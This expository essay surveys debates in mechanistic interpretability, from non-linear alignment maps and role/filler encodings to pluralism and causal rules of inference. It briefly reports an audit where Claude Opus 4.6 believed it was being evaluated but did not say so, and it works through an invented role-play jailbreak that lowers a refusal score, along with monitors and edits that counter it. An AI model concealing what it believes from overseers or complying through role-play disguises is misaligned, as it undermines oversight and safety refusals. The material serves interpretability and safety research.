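Geiger and colleagues worry that allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, could rule out meaningful structure. They want a theory that permits any division into parts with separate mechanisms, and would leave experiments to decide which divisions are useful. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what goes wrong if the map can be anything reversible. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that does the task, in the sense that they agree under every swap of values that the systems can themselves produce. The proof needs five assumptions:

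- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always give different activations.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, the argument is that the activation identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have, whether or not the network ever computes it. After a swap, the map can output whichever activation makes the rest of the network give the answer that the algorithm requires. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to keep the input distinguishable and respond to the activation it receives.

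The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly keep their inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding. They acknowledge that the third assumption can fail, because some networks cannot produce every output.

Their experiments go beyond the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. They tested an algorithm for indirect object identification on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, so a perfect score does not show that a model has learned anything. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them after training, less accurately.

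The choice of map also changed where a variable seemed to be. When a small network compared two pairs of objects, linear maps found the equality variables in its early layers but worked much less well in the third. Non-linear maps found them equally well in every layer. An analyst who used only linear maps might therefore conclude that the third layer no longer represents the variables separately.

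The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. An algorithm that only copied the first object into a variable scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the non-linear map being too small. The maps for names also failed when the test prompts used names absent from training. Testing on new names is useful because it should expose a map that has memorised its answers rather than found a general position signal.

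Linear maps gave more sensible results during training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A large non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start, but the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards linear representations because of this, but cannot justify the preference formally. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

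A claim that a variable is in layer 10 is therefore incomplete without the kind of map used to find it. The finding is substantial if the map is a rotation that also works on new names, but it may tell us almost nothing if the map could be any reversible function.

### The case for real joints

One response to these problems is that a network may have natural parts that today's tests cannot pick out. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim as carving neural networks "at their joints", a metaphor from Plato. On this view, feature splitting and unstable circuits result from poor methods.

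The best recent evidence that networks have such structure comes from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. The idea is that networks store a sentence as a set of words (fillers), each tied to its position in the structure (a role). Simply adding the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same total. The proposed encoding avoids this by multiplying each filler vector by a role vector before adding:

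$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a table of numbers. Let "cats" be (1, 0) and "dogs" (0, 1), and let the subject and object roles also be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{bmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{bmatrix},$$

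so word order is no longer lost.

The researchers fitted this formula to the representations of small networks and seven language models. When they replaced a network's representations with the formula's output, the network's behaviour changed little. They could also move "clever" from one role to another, so that a model given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula also worked for combinations it had not been fitted to, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence when the fitting data had included that word only in other roles. A map that had memorised each sentence could not have done this, so the result is better evidence against the concern about overly powerful maps than a high score alone would be.

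This division is still not unique. Stretching every filler vector and undoing the stretch in $W$ leaves every encoding the same, so the method identifies the scheme but not one true vector for "cats". Other schemes can also tie words to positions. The formula describes how a network stores a structure but not which heads or MLP blocks built it, which an analyst would need to know to trace a mistake in building it.

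The correct division may be at a different level from the one researchers have been studying. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that implemented it changed. In other work, separately trained autoencoders learned different features, but the subspaces those features occupied were reproducible. If this pattern is general, an analyst who has correctly identified the algorithm and the subspace may still be wrong to insist on a particular head or feature.

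### Units for a purpose

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a network need not have one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. A neuron's firing is a single step in an account of a brain circuit, but the opening and closing of ion channels explains the firing itself. Williams and colleagues want researchers to judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different purposes to need different decompositions, a view philosophers call explanatory pluralism.

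Even when a person chooses the question, the system's behaviour can determine which division is right. Geiger and colleagues borrow the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that crimson caused the peck, because this suggests that the bird would have ignored scarlet. "Red" is the better unit because the bird responds to any shade of red.

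The biological comparison works best when one division fits inside another, as cells fit inside organs. In the XOR network, the count merges two neurons, so the two accounts fit together. Many divisions of a language model do not nest. A learned attention unit may take part of its output from each of several heads, while each head contributes to many learned units. Pluralism is less satisfying in such cases, because even if both divisions are useful, we still need a way to translate an error found in one into an error in the other.

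Some large research groups have recently put more weight on usefulness. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. The team now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for unstated misaligned intentions and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from what models do write. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

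One of Anthropic's newer tools barely divides the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods. Lindsey does not consider such tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

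These decisions are weak evidence about whether a correct division exists, because a team can believe that one exists and still decide that finding it would take too long.

### Rules before units

A third group of researchers thinks the argument about units starts with the wrong question. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state three things before making a claim: the exact quantity they want to measure, the interventions needed to measure it, and the equivalence class, meaning the explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. For the XOR network, "OR and not AND" and "exactly one of OR and AND" are in the same class until the analyst can swap activations as well as observe ordinary runs.

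Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if the tone and topic of a set of texts always change together, a method trained on them cannot separate tone from topic, however good its units look. One can separate them by finding texts where only one changes.

Hu and colleagues propose principles that researchers can apply repeatedly. They treat the unit as a hypothesis, and they distinguish information that is present from information the network uses, and the role of each part from how the parts are organised. They also ask how much a finding depends on the method of measurement. Their examples from neuroscience resemble backup heads. Briefly silencing one song region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird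 recovers. In mice preparing a movement, activity in one half of a brain area recovered after researchers silenced that half, but not when they silenced both halves. Researchers needed both interventions to learn that each half could restore the other.

This approach is the easiest of the three to defend, because it mostly requires people not to claim more than they have tested. Its weakness is that analysts can only test parts that someone has proposed. Hu and colleagues partly address this by having researchers revisit their choice of unit after each round of evidence.

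### One jailbreak and three uses

These positions differ most clearly when researchers want several things from the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their running example. In an invented version, a chat model refuses a request if its refusal score is above zero, and two parts of the model contribute to that score.

| Request | From recognising harm | From the role-play | Score | Response |
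|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | Complies |
| Harmful, in plain words | 4 | 0 | 4 | Refuses |
| Harmful, disguised in a role-play | 1 | −3 | −2 | Complies |

A monitor that has to flag the disguised request could check whether the first contribution is above 0.5, but a classifier that reads a whole layer might do equally well. For monitoring, it is enough that the activations contain the information. The monitor's success would not show that the model uses that information, so it is little evidence about whether the network has one correct division.

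Two edits make the model refuse the disguised request. Adding 3 to every score raises that request's score to 1, but the model then refuses harmless requests too. Removing the role-play's contribution also raises the score to 1 and leaves harmless requests at 0. Someone who believes in one correct division can reasonably argue that the second edit does less damage because it acts on a real part of the mechanism. A pluralist can accept this result too, since the division is justified by its usefulness. Evidence that the same two parts predict the effects of new edits on new prompts would more strongly favour the view that one correct division exists.

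The model would have refused without the role-play's −3. It would also have refused if it had recognised the harm as clearly as in the plain request, since 4 − 3 = 1. The role-play and the disguise are therefore both correct explanations of why it complied. The role-play explains why the disguised request succeeded when the same words outside a role-play would have failed, while the disguise explains why it succeeded when a plain request inside a role-play would have failed. This is the best case for pluralism, because which correct explanation to give depends on the question, even after everyone has agreed on the parts.

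But usefulness is not enough to judge an explanation. Adding 3 would also have made the model refuse. The missing 3 cannot explain why the model refused the plain request and complied in the other case, because it was missing from both.

Explicit rules of inference help to separate these claims. According to Joshi and colleagues, the monitor supports a claim about what an analyst can read from the activations, and the edit supports a claim about what changes refusal on the tested prompts. Explaining this particular failure requires a claim about what would have happened on the same prompt, and they regard most such claims as very hard to verify. But the difficulty depends on how the claim is worded. An analyst with access to the model can rerun the prompt with a stated change to the activations and see whether the model refuses. Showing that the change made the model recognise the harm and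 altered nothing else is much harder.

The rules would not have led an analyst to look for harm recognition and role-play. If one layer wrote both contributions, an analyst who treated whole layers as components would see a single contribution of −2, and could follow every rule without finding either cause.
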